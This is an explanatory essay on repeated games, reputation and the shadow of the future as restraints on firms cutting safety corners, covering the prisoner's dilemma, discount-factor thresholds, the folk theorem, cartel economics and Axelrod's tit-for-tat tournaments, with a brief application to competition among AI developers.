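# Repeated interaction, reputation and the shadow of the future as restraints on corner-cutting

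## Why do rivals cut corners, and what changes when they meet again?

Corner-cutting means saving money or time on safety to gain on a rival, as when a drug maker shortens a trial or an airline inspects its planes less often. Law is the usual remedy, but firms and governments often hold back even where no law compels them. They do so partly because they expect to meet the same rivals again, and partly because customers, partners and regulators remember past conduct and can penalize them for it. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes both motives precisely, and much of the research on them starts from a game with two players and two choices.

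### A single meeting

Suppose two firms, A and B, are developing the same kind of product. Each must choose, without knowing what the other will do, whether to develop carefully or cut corners. A careful firm tests fully and accepts a delay when a test finds a fault. A firm that cuts corners skips part of that work and reaches the market sooner. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both cut corners, neither gains an advantage and both face a higher risk of accidents, so each earns 1. If only one cuts corners, it takes most of the market and earns 5, while its careful rival earns 0.

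| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| **A cuts corners** | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

The numbers are the ones that the political scientist Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used for his standard example.

If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful too and 5 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A earns nothing by being careful and 1 by cutting corners too. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and does not need to predict B's choice. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms cut corners and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by being careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reach this choice.

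The outcome in which both firms cut corners is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. A firm that became careful by itself would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. The outcome in which both are careful is not an equilibrium, because either firm could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by cutting corners. Unenforceable promises do not solve the problem, because A still does better by cutting corners even if B fully intends to keep its promise to be careful.

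Game theorists call a game a prisoner's dilemma when a player does best by cutting corners alone, next best when both take care, worse when both cut corners, and worst as the only careful one. Axelrod adds a second condition, that mutual care must beat the average of the best and worst payoffs. Here that average is 2.5, so the firms cannot escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. The name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker told to explain the game, about two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess.

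Whether a real industry fits the table depends above all on the gap between 3 and 1. The firms must prefer a world in which everyone is careful to one in which nobody is. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats this preference as a condition for applying the idea to companies that build AI systems. It argues that competitive pressure could lead such companies to invest too little in safety and security. If the companies would themselves prefer levels of risk closer to what is best for society, as it suggests many would, responsible development is a collective action problem, meaning one in which everybody wants a result that nobody has reason to bring about alone. A company that expects accidents to fall entirely on other people may not have this preference, in which case meeting its rivals again would give it no reason to change.

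Law can change the payoffs in the table directly. If cutting corners always brought a penalty of more than 2, a firm would end below 3 if it cut corners alone and below 0 if its rival did too. Care would then be the better choice in both cases, which would end the dilemma. Axelrod counts getting people out of prisoner's dilemmas in this way among the primary functions of government. He also observes that a penalty too small to end the dilemma can still help, because it reduces the temptation that other restraints have to outweigh. Those restraints matter most where penalties are small, slow or uncertain.

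### Meeting again

If the two firms bring out a new product every year, they face the same choice each time. A single encounter is called the stage game, and the series is called a repeated game. The table is unchanged, so cutting corners still earns more in any year taken by itself. But B can now make next year's choice depend on what A did this year, and A knows it.

A strategy in a repeated game is therefore a rule that sets a player's move after every possible history. B might follow tit for tat, which starts careful and then copies whatever the rival did last time (the rule that won Axelrod's computer tournaments). Or it might follow the harsher grim trigger, which stays careful until anyone cuts corners and then cuts corners for ever. But if B cuts corners every year whatever A does, A's best course is the same as in a single meeting. Repetition restrains A only if B's later conduct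 depends on A's.

How strongly the link restrains A depends on how much later rounds count. Game theorists express this with the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. Two things go into it. The first is patience. If A values a payoff next year at 95 percent of the same payoff today, its patience is 0.95. The second is the chance that there will be a next round at all, since either firm may go bankrupt, leave the market or sell itself to a competitor. Put that chance at 0.9. Then

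δ = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, or about 0.86.

A payoff of 3 next year counts for about 2.6 today, and a payoff of 3 the year after for about 2.2.

Impatience and the chance that the game will end have the same effect on predicted choices. *Infinitely Repeated Games*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives two readings of the discount factor δ: either the player cares more about the near term, or it cares equally about the future but expects the game to end in any round with probability 1 − δ. Nash had already made this point in his comments on a draft of the RAND report. A perfectly patient firm that sees a 14.5 percent chance each year of the contest ending will thus behave like an impatient firm that is certain the contest will continue. An observer therefore cannot tell from a firm's neglect of the future alone whether its managers are short-sighted or its market is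 unstable, though the two problems would need quite different remedies.

The discount factor also gives the present value of a whole series of payoffs. One point in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ), or about 6.9 when δ is 0.855. Two firms that are careful every year therefore collect about 20.7 each in present terms, compared with about 6.9 each if both cut corners every year.

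Suppose B plays tit for tat and A considers abandoning care for good. A would earn 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year, because B would stop taking care too. At this discount factor, A's total would be about 10.9, compared with 20.7 if it stayed careful. A would gain 2 in the first year but lose 2 in every later year, and the later losses add up to nearly 12.

The result reverses when the future counts for little. Axelrod made the same comparison at two discount factors. At 0.9, constant care against tit for tat earns 30 points and constant corner-cutting earns 14. At 0.3, care earns 4.3 and corner-cutting earns 5.4. The firms, the payoffs and B's readiness to retaliate are the same, and only the weight of later rounds has changed.

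Axelrod called that influence the "shadow of the future". It is the measurable effect that expected later rounds have on a choice made now, and it grows with δ. People appear to respond to it in practice. For *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, the economist Dal Bó ran laboratory prisoner's dilemmas in which a random rule decided whether play continued, and found more cooperation when another round was more likely.

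The discount factor, δ, compares one round with the next, so it depends on how long a round lasts. If a firm values a payoff two years away at half its present worth, patience alone gives a δ of 0.5 when rivals meet every two years and about 0.92 when they meet every quarter. This is why Axelrod recommends making encounters more frequent, for instance by dividing a disarmament treaty into many small stages, so that cheating at any one stage gains little and the other side can respond at the next. The advice assumes that each side can see whether the other has kept to its stage.

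For repetition to restrain the firms, they must also not know in advance which round will be the last. If they do, nothing restrains them in that round, so they have no reason to take care in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Reciprocity and reputation

The restraint described so far has relied on B. This is reciprocity, which the rivals enforce themselves by answering like with like. Reputation brings in other people. Axelrod describes a player's reputation as the beliefs others hold about the strategy it will use, which they usually form by watching how it treats third parties. He deliberately leaves reputation out of his basic game, where two players know nothing about each other except their shared history. Writers sometimes use the word more loosely for any memory of past conduct, including the rival's memory. The narrower use is more helpful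 here because one restraint can operate without the other.

If B stays careful no matter what A does, reciprocity does not restrain A, which could take 5 every year instead of 3. Outsiders may still restrain it. Customers who learn that A skipped its tests may pay less for its products, insurers may charge it more, good engineers may leave, and a regulator may inspect it more closely. These reactions would lower the 5 in the table. With δ at 0.855, they would have to lower it by a little over 2.3 a year from the second year onwards before constant corner-cutting became worse for A than staying careful. Because most of that loss comes later, reputation also depends on the shadow of the future. Neither reciprocity nor reputation does much to restrain a firm that expects to be gone in a year.

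For reciprocity to restrain A, B only has to find out what A did, which B may be well placed to do as a competitor in the same line of work. For reputation to restrain A, the news has to reach people outside the contest, who may lack the expertise to judge it and who must also be able to take their money or labour elsewhere.

Punishment by a rival and punishment by customers also have different side effects. When B responds to A's corner-cutting by cutting corners too, it adds to the behavior it is trying to deter. The market then has two rushed products instead of one, and anyone harmed by unsafe products suffers along with A. A customer who walks away punishes A without making anything less safe. But B can already retaliate and needs only one decision to do so, while a thousand customers may each prefer to leave the protest to the others.

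Neither restraint needs goodwill. In Axelrod's example of trench warfare in the First World War, front-line soldiers often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the soldiers opposite did the same, even though this violated their commanders' orders. This was possible because the same small units faced each other for long periods, and both sides knew it. Axelrod concludes that cooperation of this kind needs a durable relationship but not friendship. Reputation also works without goodwill, since a customer who leaves is protecting himself and a regulator is doing a job. If a firm's managers care about the people their product might hurt, the payoffs should already include that concern, because it makes the 5 worth less to them. The theory addresses the harder case, in which concern for others doesn't lower that payoff.

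### What the example leaves out

The model has only two firms, two choices and four fixed payoffs. Its assumption of equal payoffs is harmless, because a large firm and a small one face the same dilemma as long as each ranks the four outcomes in the same order. But the model also omits things that directly affect whether restraint would hold.

Real industries usually have more than two firms. If one of five cuts corners and another retaliates by doing the same, the three careful firms suffer along with the offender and may not be able to tell who started it. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of models with many players, finds that the scope for cooperation depends on who deals with whom, what information they have, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. The example fixes all three by assumption.

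It also assumes that A and B each learn immediately and without error what the other did. Much safety work is invisible from outside, so a rival sees the release date but has to guess what testing was done. Axelrod lists uncertainty about the other player's last move among the features his basic framework leaves out.

The table leaves out bystanders. Its payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 are the firms' own gains and losses, so an accident counts only as far as it harms the firms. Cooperation between rivals can also be bad for everyone else. The conditions that help two firms stay careful also help them keep their prices high, and Axelrod suggests using the theory in reverse in such cases, to make collusion harder. Restraint on safety roughly serves both the firms and the public, though the level of care that suits the firms best may still be lower than the public would choose.

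Finally, the example assumes that the contest goes on. In Axelrod's basic game, neither player can eliminate the other or leave, and the discount factor stays the same whatever the players do. But a firm that cuts corners might gain enough in a single round to drive its rival out of the market, or to move so far ahead that the rival's retaliation no longer hurts. The prospect of another round is supposed to deter corner-cutting, but here corner-cutting could prevent that round. A would collect its 5, and B would have no second year in which to bring A down to 1.

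## When can repeated play keep rivals careful?

Suppose for now that the contest continues, so B always gets its second year. Repeated play can then keep both firms careful if they give later rounds enough weight, and the payoffs in the table determine how much weight is needed.

### How much the future has to count

Let both firms follow grim trigger. If A stays careful, so does B, and A earns 3 in every round. One point in every round is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, so A's total is

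3/(1 − δ).

If A cuts corners instead, it earns 5 in this round. B will then cut corners in every later round whatever A does, so A's best reply is to do the same and earn 1 each time. Because that series begins one round later, it is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, and A's total is

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

A therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ. The right-hand side simplifies to 5 − 4δ, so 4δ must be at least 2, which means

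δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 1/2, staying careful and cutting corners are both worth 6. A gains nothing by waiting until year ten to cut corners, because it will then face the same comparison as now. B could not keep A careful at a lower δ with a different threat, because the worst B can do to a firm that acts in its own interest is to cut corners forever, and grim trigger already threatens that.

The same steps work for any prisoner's dilemma. Write T for the temptation (what a lone corner-cutter earns), R for the reward of mutual care, and P for the punishment payoff when both cut corners. Then mutual care can last if

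δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what A gains this round by cutting corners, and the bottom is how far its payoff then falls. In the running example this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. Rasmusen's (2005) textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* uses payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 and reaches the same 1/2, which corresponds to a discount rate of 100 percent per round. He concludes that only extremely impatient players would feel much temptation, but this depends on the payoffs. At the δ of 0.855 from the earlier example, care remains worthwhile until the payoff from cutting corners reaches about 14.8, nearly five times what a careful firm earns. The payoff could be higher than that in a market where the first firm to release a product takes almost everything.

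The payoff of 0 that a careful firm earns against a corner-cutter does not appear in the formula, because A is deciding whether to exploit a rival it knows to be careful and so never expects to be the victim. That payoff matters once A is unsure what B will do.

### The folk theorem

If players value the future enough, repeated play can sustain mutual care, but it can also sustain almost any other pattern of conduct that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on it. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof. Robert Aumann later carried out the first full formal analysis of infinitely repeated games, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005).

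A set of average payoffs per round, one for each player, is feasible if the players can produce it by repeating one outcome in the table or by moving among several in fixed proportions. An average of 3 each is feasible, but 4 each is not, because no outcome in the table gives the two firms more than 6 in total.

A set of payoffs is individually rational if every player gets more than its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it foresees their moves and responds as well as it can. If B is careful, A can get 5, and if B cuts corners, A can still get 1 by doing the same. A's minmax payoff is therefore 1. It is feasible for A to stay careful forever while B cuts corners, but A would get 0 and so would abandon the arrangement.

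*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) restates the early version of the folk theorem. For every feasible and individually rational set of payoffs, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs if players discount the future little enough. In the proof, each player follows its part of a pattern until somebody departs from it, after which the others hold the offender to its minmax payoff forever. However, a Nash equilibrium does not require that the others would still want to punish the offender when the time came.

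Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder threat that avoids this problem. After any departure from the pattern of play, the players return for ever to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Each is then already making its best reply to the others, so none has a reason to stop. If δ is high enough, this threat can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than that equilibrium does. The result is subgame-perfect, meaning that nobody gains by departing at any point, even after someone has broken the pattern. Friedman was concerned only with Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that his strategies also pass this stricter test.

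In some games, rivals can push a player well below its payoff in the one-shot equilibrium, which is a harsher punishment than Friedman's theorem uses. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that with two players, every feasible and individually rational set of payoffs can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. After any departure, both players hold each other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. If either departs during the punishment, it restarts.

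With three or more players, it may be impossible to keep everyone's payoff low at once. The others must then punish only the offender, and since punishing can hurt them too, they need a slightly higher average payoff afterwards as a reward. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore require the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the set must be a solid, not a flat sheet or a line, so that the players can raise one payoff without raising the others in step.

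In their counterexample, three players each choose between two options, and each earns 1 if all three choose alike and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet for any δ below 1, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives each player at least 1/4, the average payoff if all three chose at random. Punishers always receive the same payoff as the offender, so nobody can reward them for punishing without rewarding the offender too.

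Rival firms rarely have such perfectly shared interests. Rasmusen notes that a prisoner's dilemma with many players meets the condition if a lone corner-cutter earns more than its careful rivals. A later result by Abreu, Dutta and Smith, summarized in Manea's lecture slides *Repeated Games* (2016), requires only that no two players have the same payoffs, even after rescaling. Manea also points out that in a prisoner's dilemma the one-shot equilibrium gives everyone the minmax payoff, so Friedman's simpler theorem covers every case. The harsher punishments would matter only if firms could hurt each other in some way besides cutting corners. If B could hold A's payoff to 0, for instance by withholding a licence that A needed, the minimum δ for mutual care would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, provided B could be relied on to do it.

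### More rivals

Competition economists have worked out what happens to the threshold as firms multiply, because they want to know which markets are prone to price-fixing. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, start from firms that sell an identical product at the same cost. Suppose n such firms keep to a high price that earns them a total profit of π per round, shared equally. If one of them undercuts the others very slightly, it takes all the customers and the whole of π for one round. A price war follows, and nobody makes a profit again. Keeping to the price pays if

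(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The general formula gives the same answer, with T equal to π, R to π/n and P to 0. The threshold for δ is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. At a δ of 0.855, at most six firms could hold the price up. Each additional member reduces every firm's share, so each firm has less to lose in a price war and more to gain by taking the others' customers.

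A price cartel is an imperfect model of a safety pact because its members face a different temptation. A seller that undercuts by a cent can win every customer at once, while a firm that skips tests may gain a few months or some part of the market. The cartel arithmetic carries over only if the temptation grows with the number of careful rivals. In a version of the running example with n firms, a lone corner-cutter might earn its usual 3 plus 2 at the expense of each careful rival. Its payoff is then 3 + 2(n − 1), and the general formula gives 1 − 1/n, the same threshold as for the cartel. But if it gains only 2 in all, however many rivals it has, the threshold stays at 1/2 for any number of firms.

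| Number of firms | Minimum δ for a price cartel | Highest interest rate per round the cartel can bear | Lone corner-cutter's payoff that gives a safety pact the same minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% | 11 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 17% | 15 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% | 21 |

The evidence on how many rivals can sustain cooperation is mixed. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, studied mergers that the European Commission had challenged because they might lead to tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. They found that the Commission saw this danger almost only in markets with two firms of similar size. Laboratory experiments on tacit collusion gave similar results, according to Davies and Olczak (2008), but prosecuted cartels had six members on average, often of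 very different sizes. One plausible reason is that cartel members talk to each other and organize, while tacit colluders do not. Larger cartels may also be easier to catch, which would raise the average size of those prosecuted. If communication explains the difference, a safety pact that firms negotiate openly might hold among more of them than the merger cases suggest.

### What a safety pact needs

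Patience is the condition the threshold measures directly, and it varies from firm to firm. If four members of a pact have a δ of 0.9 and the fifth expects to run out of money within a year, the fifth will gain by cutting corners first. Levenstein and Suslow (2011) found in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* that changes in individual firms' discount rates had a significant effect on how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not. Low interest rates would therefore not save a safety pact with one member that was running out of money.

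Long gaps between rounds weaken a pact in the same way. If δ is 0.855 a year, two firms that compete once every four years have a δ of 0.53 per round, which is just enough in the running example. At five years it drops to 0.46 and the pact fails. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government buying vaccines in bulk, which makes auctions rarer and each one more valuable, so sellers find it harder to keep prices up together.

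Even a patient firm may cheat when the stakes are unusually high. In the two-firm cartel, if demand moves at random between 50% above and 50% below its average, the minimum δ needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A firm that cheats in a good round captures an unusually large market, but the punishment takes away only average profits in later rounds. Similarly, a safety pact would be weakest in the year when a valuable new market opened.

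The pact must also be open-ended. A constant chance that it will end in any given year needs no separate treatment, since δ already includes that chance. Rasmusen contrasts this with a game that must end at some uncertain time before a fixed date, which unravels like any game with a known last round. By strict logic, a pact to keep up safety tests only until a law took over on a set date would unravel in the same way, but Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that in practice cooperation is likely in long games with a known end.

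Rivals also have to see enough of each other's conduct to react to it, though not all of it. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the theorem to games in which players observe only a public result that depends partly on chance, such as a market price. Its central condition is that departures by different players must produce different patterns of results. A safety pact would fail this test if its members learned only how many accidents the whole industry had suffered, because a rise in that number would not show which firm was responsible, and the members would have to punish everyone or nobody.

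The punishment must also leave the offender worse off than restraint would have. In the running example, each firm loses 2 a round when the pact returns to mutual corner-cutting, but some firms would lose much less. If mutual corner-cutting paid 2.5 instead of 1, the minimum δ would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and at a δ of 0.855 the pact would fail once that payoff passed about 2.66. A firm whose accidents mostly harm other people, or one that expects to win an all-out race, may be close to that level. In some industries, firms can punish a single offender. In a European case against the shipping group Compagnie Maritime Belge, the argument was that shipping lines had chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with the ships of one targeted company. Members of a safety pact who retaliate by testing less cannot single out the offender in this way.

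Finally, membership has to be stable. Ivaldi and colleagues suppose that in each round there is a probability μ that a newcomer enters for that round and competes away the profits of cooperation. Two firms then need a δ of at least 1/(2 − μ), which is 0.67 when μ is one half. The same formula holds in the running example if a newcomer's arrival reduces both firms' payoffs to 1 for that round, whatever they have done. At a δ of 0.855, the firms could tolerate a chance of entry of up to 83 percent a year. But if the newcomer stays, it ends the benefit of the pact permanently, and the tolerable chance drops to about 41 percent. In either case, the entrant never promised restraint, so it can release a less tested product while the members are still testing theirs. The risk of this each year makes the members' own restraint worth less.

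The history of cartels suggests that this condition deserves more attention than the theory gives it. In their review, *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) found that cheating and poor monitoring only occasionally break up cartels. Entry by outsiders and the need to adjust the agreement when economic conditions change are bigger problems, and price wars often result from bargaining over those adjustments. Their 2011 estimates are consistent with this. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to collapse, and Levenstein and Suslow write that cartels that have to punish are not stable. Cartels with a plan for sharing out changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up.

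In the simple model, an effective threat never has to be carried out, so visible retaliation is a sign that something has already gone wrong. The 2011 result could mean that retaliation destroys cartels, or only that cartels in trouble resort to it. Either way, a safety pact would probably gain more from an agreed way to change its rules as products and members change than from a harsher penalty.

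### What the theorem leaves open

Even when every condition holds, the theorem shows only that restraint is possible. Mutual corner-cutting is an equilibrium of the repeated game at any δ, because a firm that expects its rival to cut corners for ever can do no better than cut corners itself. Many other patterns are equilibria too. At a δ of 0.855, for example, A could stay careful every year while B cut corners every third year, with both firms threatening to cut corners for ever if either departed from this pattern. Over three years A would earn 6 and B would earn 11, but A would still do better than the 3 it would earn from mutual corner-cutting. At any δ above 1/4, two firms can also keep taking turns to cut corners while the other stays careful, even where they are too impatient to sustain mutual care.

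Rasmusen calls it meaningless to claim that a particular behavior arises in a perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, since almost any behavior does. Repeated play can therefore sustain price-fixing as well as careful testing. Ivaldi and colleagues wrote their report to help regulators recognize the conditions that sustain cooperation and prevent mergers from strengthening them.

Economists have looked for ways to narrow the range. One promising approach used games with a known last round, in which players see a small chance that a rival is "crazy" and will follow some fixed rule regardless of its payoffs. That small doubt can sustain cooperation, and early models of this kind had far fewer equilibria. But Fudenberg and Maskin proved, for two-player games, that a modeler can obtain approximately any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing the right kind of craziness, however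 small its probability. The predicted outcome therefore depends on which kind the modeler assumes. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that some kinds may still be more believable than others, which gives a basis for argument but does not produce a definite prediction.

The threshold is still useful for ruling out mutual care when δ is too low, and for comparing industries by whether a given feature raises or lowers the threshold. Ivaldi and colleagues make such comparisons, though they concede that theory does little to predict whether firms will reach a cooperative equilibrium, or which one. The method works best in simple examples, where the threshold is an exact number. The general theorem fixes how well players can observe each other and then lets δ approach 1. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Topics in Repeated Games* that this leaves open how patience, observation and payoffs together determine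 the prospects for cooperation.

Firms that want to cooperate must also agree on what counts as cooperation. Ivaldi and colleagues describe sellers of differing products who can see each other's output but cannot tell which actions would upset a competitor. A price cut clearly would, but a quality improvement or a Christmas promotion might or might not. Members of a safety pact would face similar doubts. If a firm halves its testing time because it has bought better equipment, its rivals could wrongly conclude that it has cut corners and retaliate.

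Even with clear rules, each firm has to believe that the other will follow them. Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B will follow grim trigger, and otherwise expects B to cut corners every year. If A starts careful and B cuts corners, A earns 0 instead of 1 in the first year and cuts corners from then on, so it loses 1 in total. If B is careful, A gains the difference between the payoff from lasting care and a single 5 followed by 1s. At a δ of 0.855 that gain is about 9.8, so A should start careful if p is above roughly 9 percent. At 0.6 the gain is only 1, so p must be at least 50 percent, and at 0.5 A would have to be certain that B will be careful. Two firms can therefore be patient enough for restraint and still never begin, because each doubts the other. Meetings and published commitments may help even if they enforce nothing, because they can raise p without changing any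 payoff.

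## What have tournaments and experiments shown about reciprocity?

In theory, patient rivals can sustain almost any pattern of conduct, from lasting care to lasting corner-cutting, so researchers have had to test which rules of conduct do well and which ones people follow. Some pitted computer programs against each other, and others paid people to play repeated games against strangers.

### Axelrod's tournaments

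*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a tournament between computer programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod invited game theorists to write the programs, which could use the full history of the game so far to choose their next move. He received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and added a program that chose at random. Every program played every other program, and a copy of itself, in games of 200 rounds with the payoffs of the running example. He ran the contest five times to reduce the effects of chance.

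Two programs that are careful in every round earn 600 points each, and two that always cut corners earn 200 each. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with an average of 504 points. It was the simplest program in the field. Most entrants knew it had done well in a preliminary tournament, and many had tried to improve on it, but none of their versions scored as well.

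Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to cut corners, leaving aside the last round or two. The eight nice programs took the top eight places, averaging between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the rest averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points against each other, so their ranking among themselves depended on how they did against the other entries. Grim trigger came last of the eight. In theory, no other threat can keep a rival careful at a lower δ, but several programs cut corners early to test their opponents, and their games against grim trigger never returned to mutual care.

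Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament. Its entrants had full information about how the first had gone (Tesfatsion 2003, *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*). The 62 entries came from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists. Games ended at random instead of after a fixed 200 rounds, so no program could plan for the last move. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again.

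In a follow-up, Axelrod ran the same entries in what Tesfatsion calls an ecological tournament. He treated scores as rates of reproduction, so high-scoring programs became more common in the next generation and low-scoring ones became rarer. Tit for tat again came out ahead. Programs that had done well by exploiting weak opponents declined once those opponents had become rare.

### Four traits and a war

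Axelrod identified four traits of successful rules from these results. A successful rule is nice, so it avoids needless conflict. It is provocable, so it responds when the other player cuts corners unprovoked. It is forgiving, so it then goes back to being careful. It is also clear enough for the other player to understand and adapt to.

An entry called DOWNING shows why the last three traits matter together. It estimated how likely its opponent was to be careful after DOWNING had been careful and after it had cut corners, then made the choice it expected to score best. Because it began by assuming that opponents would not respond at all, it cut corners in the first two rounds. The reactions of tit for tat and the second-place program led DOWNING to estimate that care would score better than cutting corners. Its games against the other six nice programs deteriorated. DOWNING came tenth, but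 its games largely determined the ranking at the top. It would have won by a large margin if it had started by assuming that opponents would respond.

Axelrod's main example of reciprocity among people is the trench truces of the First World War. If a sniper killed an enemy soldier, the sniper's side could expect an equal loss in return. If one side killed nobody for a while, the other took this as an offer and held back too. The soldiers were nice, provocable and forgiving without any agreement. Axelrod argues that the truces show mutual restraint can begin and last even in a setting that seems extremely unpromising.

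The case is weak evidence of how often reciprocity works between enemies, and soldiers in the truces had advantages that rival firms may lack. They knew at once when the other side had fired, and each risked his own life if the quiet ended. A firm may need months to learn that a competitor has skipped a test, and it may lose only a few points of market share.

### What the victory depended on

Tit for tat won both tournaments without ever outscoring an opponent. It cuts corners only in reply, so in any game its opponent cuts corners alone either as often as it does or once more. Tit for tat therefore either draws or loses by 5 points. It won the tournaments because it drew many games with high scores, while more aggressive programs won many games with low scores. In a knockout contest, where only the winner of each match goes through, it could never have won a match. Industries in which firms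 care mainly about their own profit resemble Axelrod's format. If a firm needs above all to be ahead of its rivals, the format is closer to a knockout, and even a 5-point loss counts against it.

The result also depended on who entered. Axelrod found at least three programs that would have won the first tournament had anyone submitted them. One was tit for two tats, the sample program he had sent to entrants, which cuts corners only after its rival has done so twice in a row. He concluded that even experts had underrated forgiveness. But in the second tournament tit for two tats did much worse than tit for tat, because more aggressive programs could exploit its forgiveness. The right amount of forgiveness differed between the two tournaments, and nobody could have known it beforehand.

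How well tit for tat scores depends on the other players. If fifteen players each meet the fourteen others for 200 rounds, and one plays tit for tat while the rest always cut corners, the tit for tat player averages 199 points per match and comes last, because each opponent gains a little from it in the first round. If two play tit for tat, they earn 600 each from their match with each other and average about 228, while the others average about 201. Two reciprocators can therefore outscore thirteen constant corner-cutters, which agrees with Axelrod's finding that cooperation can start from small clusters. But if one player follows tit for tat, another always cuts corners, and the other thirteen are always careful, the corner-cutter averages about 943 and tit for tat only 571. Reciprocity restrains a corner-cutter only if enough of the others reciprocate too, so a firm that is careful out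 of principle and never responds to corner-cutting can make it more profitable for everyone else.

Tit for tat also asks for more patience than grim trigger. A rival facing grim trigger in the running example stays careful if δ is at least 1/2. Against tit for tat, the rival can cut corners once, accept one round of punishment, and then return to mutual care. It earns 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. That is unattractive only if

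5 ≤ 3 + 3δ, which gives δ ≥ 2/3.

The milder punishment is therefore weaker as a deterrent, though it does far less damage when something goes wrong.

### One mistaken move

Tit for tat handles mistakes badly. Suppose both firms follow it, and A cuts corners once by accident, perhaps because a manager skipped a test without telling anyone. B copies A's move in the next round. A is careful again by then, but it copies B's corner-cutting in the round after that. Counting the mistake as round one, A cuts corners in rounds one, three and five, and B does so in rounds two, four and six.

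| Round | A | B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cuts corners by mistake | careful | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | careful | cuts corners | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | cuts corners | careful | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | careful | cuts corners | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | cuts corners | careful | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | careful | cuts corners | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | | 15 | 15 |

Without the mistake, each firm would have earned 18. The feud goes on until one of them makes another mistake. If the firm due to retaliate is careful instead, both are careful again. But if the firm due to be careful cuts corners by mistake, both are now cutting corners, and each keeps retaliating against the other. When mistakes are rare but never stop, the firms spend a quarter of the time in mutual care, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual corner-cutting, so they average 2.25 a round, the same as if each had tossed a coin every year to decide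 what to do.

In the first tournament, an entry called JOSS played tit for tat, except that it cut corners one time in ten after its opponent had been careful. Axelrod found that in its game with tit for tat, JOSS did this in round 6, and the two programs then took turns cutting corners. JOSS did it again in round 25, and from then on both cut corners in every round. JOSS won by 241 points to 236, but each would have earned 600 if both had stayed careful. Axelrod blamed JOSS's greed and the lack of forgiveness on both sides. He also noted that the full harm was easy to miss, because a player may be retaliating against a response to its own earlier move.

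One remedy is a generous version of tit for tat, which usually answers corner-cutting in kind but sometimes lets it pass. If both firms forgive one time in five, a single mistake leads on average to four rounds of retaliation before both take care again. More forgiveness would end feuds faster, but it would also give a rival a reason to cut corners on purpose. If A cuts corners once, it gains 2 points now but loses 3 next round unless B forgives. At a δ of 0.855, the gain outweighs the expected loss once B forgives more than about 22 percent of the time. At a δ of 2/3, any forgiveness makes cutting corners worthwhile for A.

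Contrition also ends the feud, because a firm that knows it caused the trouble accepts the punishment without retaliating. In the example, A makes its mistake in round 1, B retaliates in round 2, and A stays careful in round 3 because it deserved the punishment. B is also careful in round 3 because A was careful in round 2. Each firm earns 17 over the six rounds, only 1 less than if A had made no mistake. A rival can't exploit contrition as it can generosity, because a contrite firm still punishes every real offence.

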